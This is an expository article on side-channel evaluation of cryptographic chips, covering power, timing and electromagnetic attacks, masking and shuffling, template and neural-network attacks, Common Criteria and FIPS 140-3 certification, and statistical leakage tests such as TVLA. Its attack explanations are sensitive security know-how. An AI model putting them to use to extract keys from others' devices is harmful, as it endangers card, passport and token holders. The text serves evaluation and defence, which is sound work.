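# Side-Channel Security Evaluation and Deep-Learning Attacks

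## How cryptographic devices leak and how they are certified

Side-channel security evaluation tests whether cryptographic devices leak secrets through their physical behaviour. Bank cards, electronic passports and security tokens contain chips that compute with a secret key, which should never leave the chip. A *side channel* is a physical effect of computation, such as power use, electromagnetic emission or timing, that varies with secret data and so carries information about it. A person with measuring equipment may be able to use this information to work out the key, even if the cipher withstands every known mathematical attack.

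Certification schemes exist partly to catch such leaks before a product reaches its users. The two dominant schemes are Common Criteria, an international framework, and FIPS 140-3, a United States federal standard. Both rest on assumptions about what an attacker can know, obtain and measure. Since about 2016, researchers have published a growing number of attacks that use neural networks to learn from measurements, and these attacks cast doubt on some of those assumptions.

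According to the lecture slides *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, people have known since the 1960s that computers emit revealing radiation, and in 1965 the British security service MI5 placed a microphone near the Egyptian embassy's cipher machine to deduce its rotor positions. The first academic publication on side channels, which covered timing, followed in 1996.

### A signal that depends on the data

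Transistors consume power and produce electromagnetic radiation when charge moves on or off their gates. In 1999 Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, showed how much an observer can learn from these effects. They analyzed *traces*, each a recording of a side channel during one run of a cryptographic operation. Sampling a one-millisecond operation five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points.

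Suppose an 8-bit chip combines a secret key byte with a known message byte by exclusive-or, which gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, and the chip draws slightly more current for every 1 in the result. If the key byte is 10110010, the message 00000000 produces the key itself, with four 1s. The message 01001101 produces 11111111 and the highest current, and the message 10110010 produces 00000000 and the lowest. An attacker can therefore find the key byte without analysing the mathematics of the cipher, by sending all 256 possible messages and picking the one that produces the lowest current.

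Real chips are noisier, but not very different in kind. Brier, Clavier and Olivier's *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (2004) models power consumption as W = a·H(D ⊕ R) + b. Here D is the data word, R is the word the circuit held just before, and H counts the 1s, so H(D ⊕ R) is the number of bits that flip. The factor a is a scale, and b covers everything else, including noise. The example above is the case R = 0. A *leakage model* like this one describes how the measured signal depends on the secret value. Although the formula is simple for a circuit with many thousands of parts, Brier and his co-authors often found correlations between 60% and more than 90% on the chips they measured.

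Timing can be just as revealing. An RSA private-key operation raises a message to a secret exponent. A simple program does this bit by bit, squaring at every bit and doing an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. In 1996 Kocher showed, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, how to recover the exponent from the resulting differences in timing. An attacker who knows the first few bits can calculate how long that part of the work should take for each message and subtract it from the total. The remaining times vary less if the attacker guesses the next bit correctly and more if the guess is wrong. When Kocher tested this on a software library running on a 120-MHz Pentium, using 250 accurate timings, the right guess beat the wrong one in about 88% of trials. The attacker can also notice a mistake and go back, because it spoils every later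 step.

### Attacks that need only the target

*Simple power analysis* means directly interpreting a trace of a device's power consumption. In a trace from a typical smart card, Kocher and his colleagues could see all sixteen rounds of DES, the former American encryption standard. Where a program branches on a key bit, or performs squarings and multiplications that look different in the trace, the shape of the curve reveals the bit. Designers can prevent most of this leakage by ensuring that the sequence of instructions never depends on a secret. The power consumption of most ciphers wired directly into hardware varies too little for the method to reveal a key.

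*Differential power analysis* finds dependencies far too small to see. The attacker records power traces of many encryptions and picks one bit inside the computation that depends on only a few key bits. In DES it depends on six, so there are 64 guesses to try. For each guess, the attacker calculates what the chosen bit would have been in every recorded run, sorts the traces into two piles by that value, averages each pile and subtracts one average from the other. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is close to random, and the difference shrinks towards zero roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of traces. If the guess is right, a spike remains at the moments when the chip handles that bit. Repeating this eight times yields 48 of the 56 key bits, and the attacker finds the rest by trial and error. In one smart-card experiment, the spike measured about 40 microamperes,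 several times less than the ordinary variation at that point, but it was clear after 10,000 traces. Kocher and colleagues reported extracting keys from almost 50 different products by power analysis, and an adequate sampling device cost under $400 at the time.

*Correlation power analysis* predicts a whole word instead of one bit. For each key guess, the attacker computes how many bits should flip in every run, then measures how closely these predictions track the recorded power. In the exclusive-or example, guessing k of m bits wrong multiplies the correlation by (m − 2k)/m, so a single wrong bit in a byte reduces the correlation by a quarter. The method also explains the "ghost peaks" seen in the differential attack, which are spikes that appear for wrong keys. Brier and colleagues gave the example of two DES subkeys that predict the same value of one bit for 56 of 64 inputs, so an attacker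 who looks only at that bit can easily mistake one key for the other.

All three are *non-profiled attacks* because they use traces only from the target. The attacker has to assume a leakage model, usually the number of 1s or of flipped bits, and compensates for this rough model by collecting more traces. According to *SoK*, a survey of deep learning in the field (Picek, Perin and colleagues, 2023), such attacks can require millions of measurements.

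### Countermeasures

*Masking* splits each secret value into random shares, so that no single share reveals it. In the simplest version, the chip protects a value a by drawing a random mask m and processing a ⊕ m and m separately, never a itself. The power consumption at any one moment then depends on a random value, so the averaging in a basic differential attack reveals nothing about a.

A *higher-order attack* counters masking by combining several moments of the same trace. Suppose a bit a is masked with two shares. If a is 0, the shares are equal, and consumption is high at both moments or low at both. If a is 1, the shares differ, and consumption is high at one moment and low at the other. The attacker therefore needs both moments to learn a. Messerges (2000), in *Using Second-Order Power Analysis to Attack DPA Resistant Software*, confirmed this on an ST16 smart card, where a second-order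 attack broke a routine that had been altered to resist the first-order attack. More shares should help, since researchers expect the attacker's effort to grow exponentially with the order, but they also slow the computation. Tillich and Herbst (2008), in *Attacking State-of-the-Art Software Countermeasures*, cite an implementation of AES, the current standard cipher, for which second-order resistance multiplied the running time by more than forty. Other researchers broke that scheme with a third-order attack no matter how many shares it used.

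Methods with less overhead hide the signal instead of splitting the secret. *Shuffling* performs independent operations in random order, so the attacker no longer knows which byte the chip is processing at a given instant. Tillich and Herbst spread each of the 16 bytes of an AES computation over 16 possible positions, which cut the correlation available to a plain attack by a factor of about 16. They then recovered the key from an 8-bit smart card that combined shuffling with a first-order mask, drawing on 500,000 traces collected over 134 hours. The protection raised the effort more than a hundredfold over an unprotected card. They call that figure an upper limit on the gain, because a better attack might need fewer traces. They also set the masks themselves and used their values to find the relevant points in the traces.

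*Timing jitter* disturbs the clock or inserts random delays and dummy cycles, so that the same operation falls at a different place in every trace and averaging blurs it. Signal processing can sometimes undo this. Against attacks on total running time, random delay is a weak defence on its own, because the number of measurements needed grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings are enough to break a system. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second, which slows every operation by several seconds, raises that number to ten million. That is more than most attackers can gather, but far below the margins that cryptographers usually demand. The 1999 power analysis paper reports that several vulnerable products had passed reviews that used naive data processing, and recommends that testers be able to switch such timing defences off.

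*Blinding* is the counterpart for public-key operations. Before an RSA computation, the chip multiplies the message by a random number whose effect it can cancel afterwards. An attacker who knows the original message then does not know the input to the exponentiation and so cannot predict its timing. A second form changes the exponent on each run by adding a random multiple of a number chosen so that the result stays the same. Kocher cautioned that blinding the message does not provably prevent timing attacks, and that the average running time still gives some indication of how many 1s the exponent contains.

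None of these defences eliminates leakage. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) states in *Side-Channel Resistance* that a completely side-channel-free implementation is impossible. The realistic aim is to make an attack require so much equipment and so many measurements that nobody can carry it out in practice. An evaluation therefore has to estimate the effort an attack would take, and this estimate depends heavily on how good an attack the evaluator can mount.

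### Profiled attacks and neural networks

An attacker who can get a second device whose secrets are known can do better than guess the leakage model. In a *profiled attack*, the attacker builds the model on that device, then applies it to the target. *Template Attacks* (2002), by Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, introduced the classical version. For each candidate value of some key bits, the attacker collects traces, typically about a thousand, from a programmable device identical to the target. The attacker then computes the average trace and how the noise at different points varies together. These form a template, which describes the leakage as a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Given a trace from the target, the attacker calculates how probable the observed noise is under each template, keeps the few best candidates and moves on to the next key bits.

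A template attack needs few traces from the target device. Chari and colleagues applied the method to RC4, a stream cipher whose set-up phase may give an attacker only one usable trace. Simple analysis failed, and differential analysis requires more than one trace, but the template attack succeeded with one. Much of its accuracy came from modelling the noise jointly across the points of the trace. When they treated the points independently, error rates for similar keys reached 35%. They also described an attack on a commercial RSA accelerator that used electromagnetic emissions captured from as far as fifteen feet away. The method requires a second device for building the templates, and the claim that it is optimal no longer holds if the noise is not Gaussian.

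A neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, can replace the template. The attacker records traces from a device whose secrets are known and labels each one, for example with the byte the chip was processing or the number of 1s in that byte. For each trace, the network outputs a probability for every possible label, and training gradually adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct one. The attacker then runs the network on traces from the target, whose labels are unknown, and combines the results until one key candidate is clearly more likely than the others. Because a network has so many weights, it can also fit random noise in its training data, so whoever trains one has to check it on traces not used in training.

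A *learned attack* is a side-channel attack whose leakage model is a neural network fitted to traces, so nobody has to specify the form of the leakage in advance. Picek and colleagues counted 183 papers on deep-learning attacks in the six years they surveyed. The strengths commonly cited in those papers are that the method can break targets with countermeasures and that it needs less preparation of the measurements. The usual complaint is that finding settings that work is laborious. BSI's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography* describes machine learning as well established in side-channel analysis and states that the best results generally come from combining it with expert knowledge of where a system is likely to leak. A BSI team won two parts of an international contest in 2018 this way, combining a neural network with a solver for logical constraints to recover an AES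 key from power traces.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, the international standard ISO 15408, is a procedure for checking a manufacturer's claims about a product. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* (Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, 2020) describes its structure. The product, in a stated version and configuration, is the *target of evaluation*. The manufacturer describes it in a *security target*, which identifies the product, lists what needs protection and against which threats, defines the scope of the evaluation and specifies the security functions. A *protection profile* does the same for a whole category of products, such as travel documents or Java cards, without referring to a particular implementation. User communities often write these profiles. Common Criteria recommends basing a security target on a profile where one exists, but does not require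 it.

The manufacturer also declares an *evaluation assurance level* from 1 to 7. The level sets the minimum scrutiny for each part of the evaluation, including the development process, the user guidance, the security target and the search for vulnerabilities. A higher level means that evaluators checked the manufacturer's claims more rigorously, but it doesn't make those claims stronger. A product with modest claims and excellent paperwork can reach a high level, and a competing product at a lower level may be harder to break.

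Vulnerability assessment matters most for resistance to attack. Its levels run from AVA_VAN.1, for basic attackers, to AVA_VAN.5, for attackers with high attack potential. *Attack potential* is a score for the total effort an attack needs, including time, expertise and equipment. A manufacturer may raise a single component above the general assurance level, so a certificate can combine a middling overall level with the strictest vulnerability analysis. For a reader interested in side channels, the AVA_VAN level is therefore the first figure to check.

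An accredited *evaluation laboratory* (ITSEF) tests the device and reports to a *certification body*, which oversees the work and issues the certificate. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a supporting document from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, puts the testing of a new chip for AVA_VAN.5 at about three person-months once the vulnerability analysis is done. Testing a product built on an already certified chip takes one to three person-months. If a real attack would take longer than the time available, the laboratory estimates the effort from what it has measured. The developer may challenge the resulting score, and if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides.

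For smart cards, the attacks a laboratory must consider come largely from ISCI, an industry initiative that brings together certification bodies, laboratories, makers of hardware, software and cards, and service providers. One of its working groups, JHAS, maintains the state of the art in attacks. It works with two documents, a public set of scoring rules and a confidential description of the attack methods. Confidentiality keeps the methods away from criminals but also prevents a buyer from looking up what a certified product had to withstand. ENISA publishes only general outlines and refers evaluators to the certification bodies for details. Its catalogue is a minimum. The laboratory has to consider every example, chooses with the certification body which attacks to carry out, and is explicitly encouraged to look for new ones. National guidance takes the same approach. *Minimum requirements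 for evaluating side-channel attack resistance of elliptic curve implementations* (Killmann, Lange and colleagues, 2016) describes its list of tests as a baseline and makes evaluators responsible for keeping their knowledge up to date.

EMVCo, the payment industry's standards body, uses the same scoring system to evaluate payment products under a derivative of Common Criteria. EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, has also adopted it; the ENISA document builds on the rules already in use among European certification bodies and draws on input from JHAS. A new attack that JHAS accepts as relevant can therefore change what laboratories test under several schemes at once.

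### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 specifies security requirements for cryptographic modules at four increasing levels. The United States mandates the FIPS 140 standards, Canada also uses them, and some other countries, including Japan, have begun to adopt them. As under Common Criteria, an accredited laboratory tests the product and a government agency oversees the process. Unlike its predecessor, version 140-3, agreed in 2019, explicitly addresses side channels. It does so by referring to ISO/IEC 17825, whose 2016 edition describes the tests.

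In most other respects, FIPS testing differs from Common Criteria. For basic power analysis of symmetric ciphers, the 2016 edition relies on *leakage detection*, a statistical test for whether traces depend on the data processed, without trying to recover the key. The test is a variant of the t-test, a standard comparison of averages. For other cases, the laboratory runs standard differential attacks listed in the document. In both cases, the laboratory checks only whether the module meets fixed minimum criteria, and the scheme keeps the cost of checking as low as possible. A Common Criteria laboratory instead looks for the best attack it can find in the time it has and scores the effort required.

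Azouaoui and colleagues think this sets the bar rather low. In their view, the prescribed tests reflect a capable and well-resourced adversary but fall far short of the best practical adversary that Common Criteria tries to approximate. They concede that this stronger adversary is hard to define, because what counts as practical is partly a matter of opinion and changes over time. A fixed test avoids that difficulty, and any competent laboratory can repeat it at modest cost.

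## Leakage tests that end in pass or fail

A laboratory that applies a fixed test needs a rule for deciding from traces whether a device passes, without attacking it. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) argued for such rules in slides on validation, their term for checking a product against a specification, as FIPS laboratories do. They conceded that validation does not address new vulnerabilities, but thought it could be cheap and still effective if the specification was good and the tests covered enough.

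Their slides present *Test Vector Leakage Assessment* (TVLA), a form of leakage detection. Researchers at Cryptography Research, now Rambus, had proposed it in 2011 at a workshop held by NIST, the United States agency that publishes the FIPS standards.

### Fixed inputs against random inputs

Whitnall and Oswald describe the procedure in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*. The laboratory uses one key throughout. It records the device's power consumption while the device repeatedly encrypts the same plaintext, then while it encrypts random plaintexts. Experts choose the fixed plaintext to produce particular values in one of the cipher's middle rounds. The laboratory divides each set of traces in two. Using the first halves, it compares the average fixed trace with the average random trace at each point in time. If power consumption does not depend on the data, the averages should agree except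 for noise. The laboratory then repeats the comparison with the second halves. The device fails if both comparisons show a significant difference at the same point and in the same direction.

A second set of comparisons uses only the random traces. Because the laboratory knows the key, it can calculate any intermediate value, sort the traces by one bit of that value and compare the two groups. This amounts to a differential attack with the correct key already known. TVLA does this for every bit of three intermediate values, which makes 384 comparisons for AES, and adds comparisons based on whole bytes.

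The order of the measurements also matters. *Leakage Assessment Methodology* (Schneider, 2015) lists a fixed order of inputs among the pitfalls and recommends mixing fixed and random inputs in random order. If a laboratory recorded all the fixed traces first, a chip that slowly warmed up could produce a difference unrelated to the data.

To decide whether a difference is significant, the laboratory computes Welch's t-statistic at each point:

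t = (μ₀ − μ₁) / √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁)

Here μ is the mean of each group, s its standard deviation and n its number of traces. The denominator measures how far apart the two means typically lie by chance, so a t of 1 or −1 is unremarkable. The usual threshold is ±4.5. *DL-LA* (Moos, Wegener and Moradi) explains that, with more than about a thousand traces, chance alone produces a value that large with a probability below 0.00001. A strict threshold is useful because a trace with 5,000 points offers 5,000 opportunities for a false alarm. However, the original specification does not discuss the choice of parameters or whether it allows for so many comparisons.

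### The number of traces decides the verdict

Suppose the two groups differ in mean by 0.02 at one point, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 traces in each group, the denominator is about 0.0141 and t is about 1.4, so the device passes. With 200,000 in each group, the denominator shrinks to about 0.0032, t rises to about 6.3 and the same device fails. Because t grows with the square root of the number of traces, any real difference in means, however small, will eventually push t past the threshold. In this example, that takes about 101,000 traces per group. Near that number, the device is about as likely to pass as to fail, since noise typically shifts t by about 1 from one session to the next.

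A pass is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how small an effect the test could have found. Whitnall and Oswald use a standard formula for this:

N = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

N is the total number of traces in both groups, and d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. The two z values depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm and of a missed leak. If both risks are 5%, the z values are about 1.96 and 1.64, and N is roughly 52/d². Finding the difference of 0.02 takes about 130,000 traces. To find a difference half as large, the laboratory needs four times as many.

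Another remedy is to report a range instead of only a pass or fail. *Confident Leakage Assessment* adds confidence intervals to the t-test, aiming to assert the absence of leakage as well as its presence. In the example, 10,000 traces per group give a 95% interval from about −0.008 to 0.048, which includes zero but also a difference more than twice the real one. With 200,000 traces, the interval narrows to between 0.014 and 0.026. An evaluator could then state that the leak at this point is probably smaller than 0.03, but someone would still have to decide whether a leak of that size is harmless.

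### What a comparison of means misses

Masking can defeat the basic test. Suppose a chip splits a secret bit a into two shares, a random bit m and a ⊕ m, and processes both at the same instant, so their leakages add. If a is 0, the shares are equal and the sum is 0 or 2 with equal probability. If a is 1, the shares differ and the sum is always 1. The mean is 1 in both cases, so collecting more traces won't reveal a difference in the averages. But the variance is 1 when a is 0 and 0 when a is 1, so the spread of the measurements reveals the secret.

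An evaluator can detect this leak with a *second-order test*, which subtracts the mean from each measurement, squares the result and runs the same t-test on the squares. Without noise, the squares average 1 for one value of the secret and 0 for the other. Noise greatly increases the number of traces needed. If the sum is covered by noise with a standard deviation of 10, t reaches 4.5 after roughly 800,000 traces for each value of the secret, compared with about 4,000 for an unmasked bit under the same noise.

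Software usually handles the two shares at different moments, so the evaluator has to combine pairs of points, as a higher-order attacker does. A 5,000-point trace contains about 12.5 million pairs. According to Moos and colleagues, t-tests that combine several points either soon become infeasible or depend heavily on the evaluator's skill and prior knowledge of the implementation. Misaligned traces, such as those with timing jitter, also weaken the test considerably.

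Testing the mean, the variance and higher moments separately can miss leakage that is spread over several of them, which is common in masked hardware. In 2018 researchers proposed Pearson's χ²-test as a complement. It compares the whole distribution of measurements in each group and would detect the two-share leak directly, but like the basic t-test, it examines one point at a time. In *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, Standaert (2017) gives tests on moments a more limited role, as one part of an evaluation, where they help determine a "security order". In the two-share example, such tests would show that an attacker gains nothing from the mean and has to use the variance.

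### Misreading a pass and a fail

A pass does not show that a device is secure. An AES implementation from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, showed no data dependence in a preliminary test with up to 100,000 measurements. Azouaoui and colleagues report that researchers later attacked it with fewer than 2,000.

A fail doesn't show that anyone can recover the key, either. The test detects any dependence on the input, even on data that are not secret. In one example from Schneider's slides, a microcontroller running AES with masking and shuffling had detectable first-order leakage, which Schneider associates with the unmasked plaintext. An attacker who already knows the plaintext gains nothing from that leak. Differences in the middle rounds of a cipher can be just as unhelpful, because each value there depends on too many key bits for a standard differential attack to guess. More specific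 tests can separate these cases from dangerous ones, but they take more effort.

Whitnall and Oswald treat certifying vulnerability and certifying security as different goals. To certify vulnerability, a laboratory needs a low rate of false alarms, since a single detected leak fails the product. To certify security, it needs a low rate of missed leaks and must have looked everywhere a leak might be. A t-test can find evidence of a leak, but it can't prove that there is none.

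### ISO/IEC 17825 and its critics

The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825 made TVLA, in a modified form, the only required test of symmetric ciphers against differential attacks. It applies to modules that aim for security level 3 or 4, with separate pass/fail conditions for each (ISO/IEC, 2016). Level 4 requires more traces and more processing of them. The table lists the main limits, then Whitnall and Oswald's calculations for a single comparison using the full number of traces.

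| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Maximum recording time per test | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum recording time overall | 72 hours | 288 hours |
| Smallest d found, with both error risks at 5% | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Smallest d found, with both error risks at 0.001% | 0.174 | 0.055 |
| Chance of finding d = 0.01, at the 5% level | 7% | 35% |

The wording is unclear about whether the number of traces applies to each group or to both together, and whether it includes the repeat run. The standard also lets the analyst choose the fixed plaintext, as long as it preserves the special characteristics of the original plaintexts.

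Whitnall and Oswald criticise the risk of false alarms more harshly. They read the 2016 edition as accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm in each comparison, which lowers the threshold for t from 4.5 to about 2. The original threshold implies a risk of about 0.001%. The repeat run helps, because a false alarm now has to occur twice at the same point and in the same direction, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.025, or one in 800. But a trace has many points. If they are independent, a device that leaks nothing has a better than even chance of failing once the trace reaches 600 points, and a chance of more than 99% at 5,000 points. Under the original threshold, the chance stays close to zero even for traces millions of points long. Neighbouring points in real traces are often correlated, which lowers these figures, but that seems unlikely to make a 5% threshold acceptable for long traces.

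To find out how small a leak can be and still matter in practice, Whitnall and Oswald attacked three AES implementations: software on an ARM processor, software on an 8051 microcontroller and the dedicated hardware of an RFID chip. Where a simple attack reliably recovered part of the key, the smallest value of d was about 0.04. Detecting an effect of that size in a single comparison takes about 32,500 traces with both risks at 5%, so the level 3 sample is too small and the level 4 sample is large enough.

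Real traces leak at several points, and detecting one leak is enough for a fail. For a 1,400-point trace with about 30 leaking points, the level 3 sample size gave just under a 95% chance of detecting at least one, and level 4 succeeded with high probability. The 2016 sample sizes are therefore less inadequate for ordinary software than the rest of the critique might suggest.

Leaks from protected hardware can be much fainter. De Cnudde and colleagues, whom Whitnall and Oswald cite, successfully attacked masked hardware with up to 500 million traces. The critique adds a category of "tiny" effects, with d = 0.001, to represent such leaks. A single comparison at level 4 has less than a 4% chance of detecting one, and raising that chance to 95% would take nearly 52 million traces. Returning to the strict threshold would fix the false alarms but make missed leaks more likely, as the table shows.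 The only way to reduce both risks with the same test is to collect more traces, which erodes the test's advantage of needing fewer resources.

More traces would not help the test find other kinds of leaks. The 2016 edition compares only means, one point at a time, so the two-share example would pass at any sample size. It also uses only one key and, in the fixed-against-random comparison, one fixed input. AES with a 128-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of key and plaintext, and some may leak more than others.

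No reply to the critique appears to have been published. A second edition, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules*, replaced the first in January 2024. Its foreword lists three main changes: test methods that follow research trends, numbered requirements and a new introduction about how much security to expect. According to this introduction, the method can give a "low to medium" level of assurance. It can't give a high level because the testing is closed-box, meaning that the laboratory observes the module only from outside and doesn't adapt the test to features such as random masking. The introduction also warns that attackers with more resources can still exploit paths on which a module passed the test, and that more sophisticated attacks can succeed.

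These statements agree with much of the argument about missed leaks. ISO/IEC also states that beyond a certain number of traces, adding more gives little extra assurance. That is reasonable for leaks the test cannot find, such as a difference in variance when only means are compared. But for leaks it can find, a hundred times as many traces still allow the test to detect effects a tenth of the size.

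The standard still barely addresses attackers who train on a second device. ISO/IEC's final draft of *Testing methods* (2023) treats an attack as non-profiled unless it is labeled otherwise. Template attacks, which Chari and colleagues introduced two decades earlier, appear in a non-binding annex on "emerging attacks".

### Whether FIPS 140-3 enforces a leakage test

FIPS 140-3 refers to international standards for its requirements, but the validation programme run by the American and Canadian governments (CMVP) may replace those standards' annexes. Annex F of ISO/IEC 19790, which contains the main requirements, covers the metrics for testing side channels. NIST published a replacement for this annex, SP 800-140F, in March 2020 and a draft revision, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2021), in August 2021. The comment period closed the next month, and in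 January 2025 NIST added a note that it was still developing the document.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* page, last updated in November 2025, still listed the revision as a draft. It also tied validation to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and the 2017 edition of the accompanying test requirements. The 2025 edition of those requirements, ISO/IEC's *Test requirements for cryptographic modules*, has a clause on non-invasive security with separate entries for levels 3 and 4, but the page did not list it as a basis for validation. Laboratories also follow NIST's implementation guidance, which changes several times a year. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists those changes up to 20 November 2026. It includes new guidance on environmental testing and random number generation, but none on side-channel testing since at least March 2024.

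FIPS 140-3 validation does not appear to enforce ISO/IEC 17825 or any other pass/fail test for side channels. In 2020, Azouaoui and colleagues expected the 2016 tests to apply, but noted that NIST's special publications might modify them. Six years later, the revised metrics still seem unfinished. A buyer therefore cannot assume from a FIPS 140-3 certificate, even at level 3 or 4, that a laboratory measured the module's leakage.

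### A classifier as the detector

The t-test checks whether two groups of traces differ in one particular respect. Moos and colleagues developed a more general method, deep learning leakage assessment (DL-LA), which checks whether a neural network can learn to tell the groups apart.

The evaluator picks two fixed plaintexts and records traces of the device encrypting them in random order. A test with two well-chosen fixed inputs usually needs fewer traces than one that compares a fixed input with random ones. The evaluator trains a network on some of the traces, labelled by plaintext, then has it classify the rest. If the traces carry no information about the input, the network can do no better than guess. On 10,000 unseen traces, guessing gets about 5,000 right, with a standard deviation of 50. A network that classifies 5,250 correctly is five standard deviations above that, which happens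 by luck about three times in ten million. An accuracy of only 52.5% is thus strong evidence of leakage.

DL-LA produces a single probability for the whole set of traces, which the evaluator can compare directly with the probability used to set the t-test's threshold. The t-test produces a separate probability for every point, so false alarms accumulate, which evaluators mostly ignore. DL-LA avoids this problem. The evaluator also doesn't have to choose points or statistical moments beforehand, because the network can combine as many points as are useful. To locate the leak, the evaluator can analyse which points influenced the trained network most.

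Moos and colleagues tested DL-LA in nine case studies on three platforms: a reprogrammable chip (FPGA), a custom chip and an ARM microcontroller. All ran PRESENT, a cipher for small devices, with various combinations of masking and hiding. In every case DL-LA either detected leakage with fewer traces than the t-test and the χ²-test or gave higher confidence with the same number. In one case both older tests failed to detect leakage with confidence, even in versions that combine several points, but DL-LA detected it with half of the available traces.

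The number of traces needed for detection covers only the training set, so the evaluator has to record more traces for validation. Computation takes considerably longer than for a simple t-test. All nine studies used the same cipher, so it is unclear how well the chosen networks would do on AES or on public-key operations.

Moos and colleagues do not claim that DL-LA is generally superior, that it should replace the established tests or that it misses fewer leaks overall. A network that fails to separate the groups may be the wrong network for those traces. An evaluator can try others, but each attempt adds another chance of a false positive, so the evaluator must use a stricter threshold or run the final check on fresh traces. This makes DL-LA harder to turn into a fixed rule for laboratories than a formula with a threshold. Like the t-test, DL-LA can also flag harmless leaks. A network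 may distinguish two plaintexts because the chip leaks while loading them, and high accuracy does not show whether an attacker could use that leak to recover the key.

In *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, Waszkiewicz (2026) applied the t-test following ISO/IEC 17825, with 20,000 traces per configuration. The t-statistic exceeded 4.5 at 84 points in the power measurements and at 10 in the electromagnetic ones. Waszkiewicz concludes that the implementation does not meet the standard's criteria and remains vulnerable to side-channel analysis. The t-test supports the conclusion about the standard, but showing that the implementation is vulnerable would require an attack that recovers key material.

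## Learned leakage models and the assumptions they remove

Correlation, template and learned attacks aim to recover a key, not only detect leakage, and they share the same first step. For each trace and each candidate k for part of the key, the attacker computes the intermediate value v that the chip would have processed if k were correct. The attacks differ in how the attacker then judges whether the trace is consistent with v.

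A correlation attack compares a prediction, usually the number of 1s in v, with the recorded power at one point in time. A template attack uses an average trace μᵥ for each v and a covariance matrix Σᵥ, which describes how the noise at different points varies together. It scores a trace x with the Gaussian formula:

log p(x | v) = −½ (x − μᵥ)ᵀ Σᵥ⁻¹ (x − μᵥ) − ½ log |Σᵥ| + constant

The first term falls as the trace gets farther from the average, relative to the usual noise. The second term corrects for values whose traces are more widely spread.

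A learned attack replaces this formula with q(v | x), the probability that a neural network gives to v for the trace x. Training makes the average of −log q(v | x) as small as possible over traces whose v is known. For N traces from the target, the attacker then computes:

score(k) = log q(v₁ | x₁) + … + log q(v_N | x_N)

The guess k and the input of that run determine each v, and the attack selects the candidate with the highest score. A template attack sums log p in the same way, so a learned attack differs only in how it turns a trace into probabilities. In *Lessons From the Past, Challenges for the Future*, Standaert, Malkin and Yung (2022) describe machine learning as easy to fit into the existing framework for profiled attacks. They see promise in its ability to handle complicated distributions with very few assumptions.

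| | Correlation attack | Template attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training device | Not needed | Needed | Usually needed |
| Link between value and signal | The attacker chooses a model | One average trace per value | Training fits it |
| Distribution of the leakage | No explicit model | Gaussian | No fixed form |
| Points in the trace | One at a time | A few, which the attacker selects | Up to the whole trace |
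| Misaligned traces | Large loss | Large loss | Smaller loss |

### The leakage model

A correlation attack can only find leakage that its model predicts. Some hiding countermeasures exploit this by making a chip's power consumption look nearly constant. Suppose a designer balances a circuit so that a 1 in any of the first four bits of a byte raises consumption by one unit, and a 1 in any of the last four lowers it by one. Across all byte values, consumption is then uncorrelated with the number of 1s, and an attacker who uses that number as the model will fail with any number of traces. But the chip still leaks, because 11110000 and 00001111 have the same number of 1s and their consumption differs by eight units.

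A profiled attack finds this leak because it measures the signal for each value instead of predicting it. Template attacks have done so since 2002, and a network adds little here if the attacker has a training device. Without one, the attacker normally has to specify the leakage model in advance, as Ledger Donjon, a hardware wallet maker's security laboratory, explains in *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM*. The article's target is ML-KEM, a new key-agreement standard meant to withstand quantum computers. The laboratory builds on a method that Timon demonstrated on AES, in which the attacker labels the target's traces according to each key guess and trains a separate network for each guess. Only the right guess gives labels that match what the chip processed, so its network should learn best.

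This method does not remove the assumption completely. If the label is the whole byte that comes out of the AES S-box, the cipher's substitution step, a wrong key guess only rearranges the 256 labels, and a network can learn the rearranged labels just as easily. The label therefore has to discard some information, for example by keeping only the number of 1s in the byte. This makes the labels unbalanced. Of the 256 byte values, 70 contain four 1s and only one contains none, so a network that always predicts "four" is right 27% of the time without learning anything. Meier, Valencia and colleagues (2025), in *Taking AI-Based Side-Channel Attacks to a New Dimension*, introduced a training method that addresses this imbalance and reported that it significantly improved attacks without a training device. They also released their software and a set of AES traces from the nRF52840, a commercial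 chip.

### The Gaussian assumption

A Gaussian template consists only of means and covariances, so it can fail against masking with three shares if the attacker doesn't know the masks. Suppose a chip processes three shares of a secret bit at three different moments. The shares are equally likely to be 000, 011, 101 or 110 if the bit is 0, and 111, 100, 010 or 001 if it is 1. In both cases each share is 1 half the time, and any two shares agree half the time. The means and covariances are therefore the same for both values of the bit, and collecting more traces doesn't change this. (With only two shares, the covariance still reveals the secret.) A neural network can use all three points together, so in principle it can learn the difference from traces labelled only with the secret bit.

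An attacker who knows the masks on the training device can also build a template for every combination of shares and add up the probabilities of all combinations that give the same secret. This requires only the physical noise to be Gaussian, a much milder assumption. *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* still ranks the template attack as the most powerful in information-theoretic terms. If the noise is Gaussian and the attacker has enough traces to estimate the templates, a network can match the template attack but not beat it.

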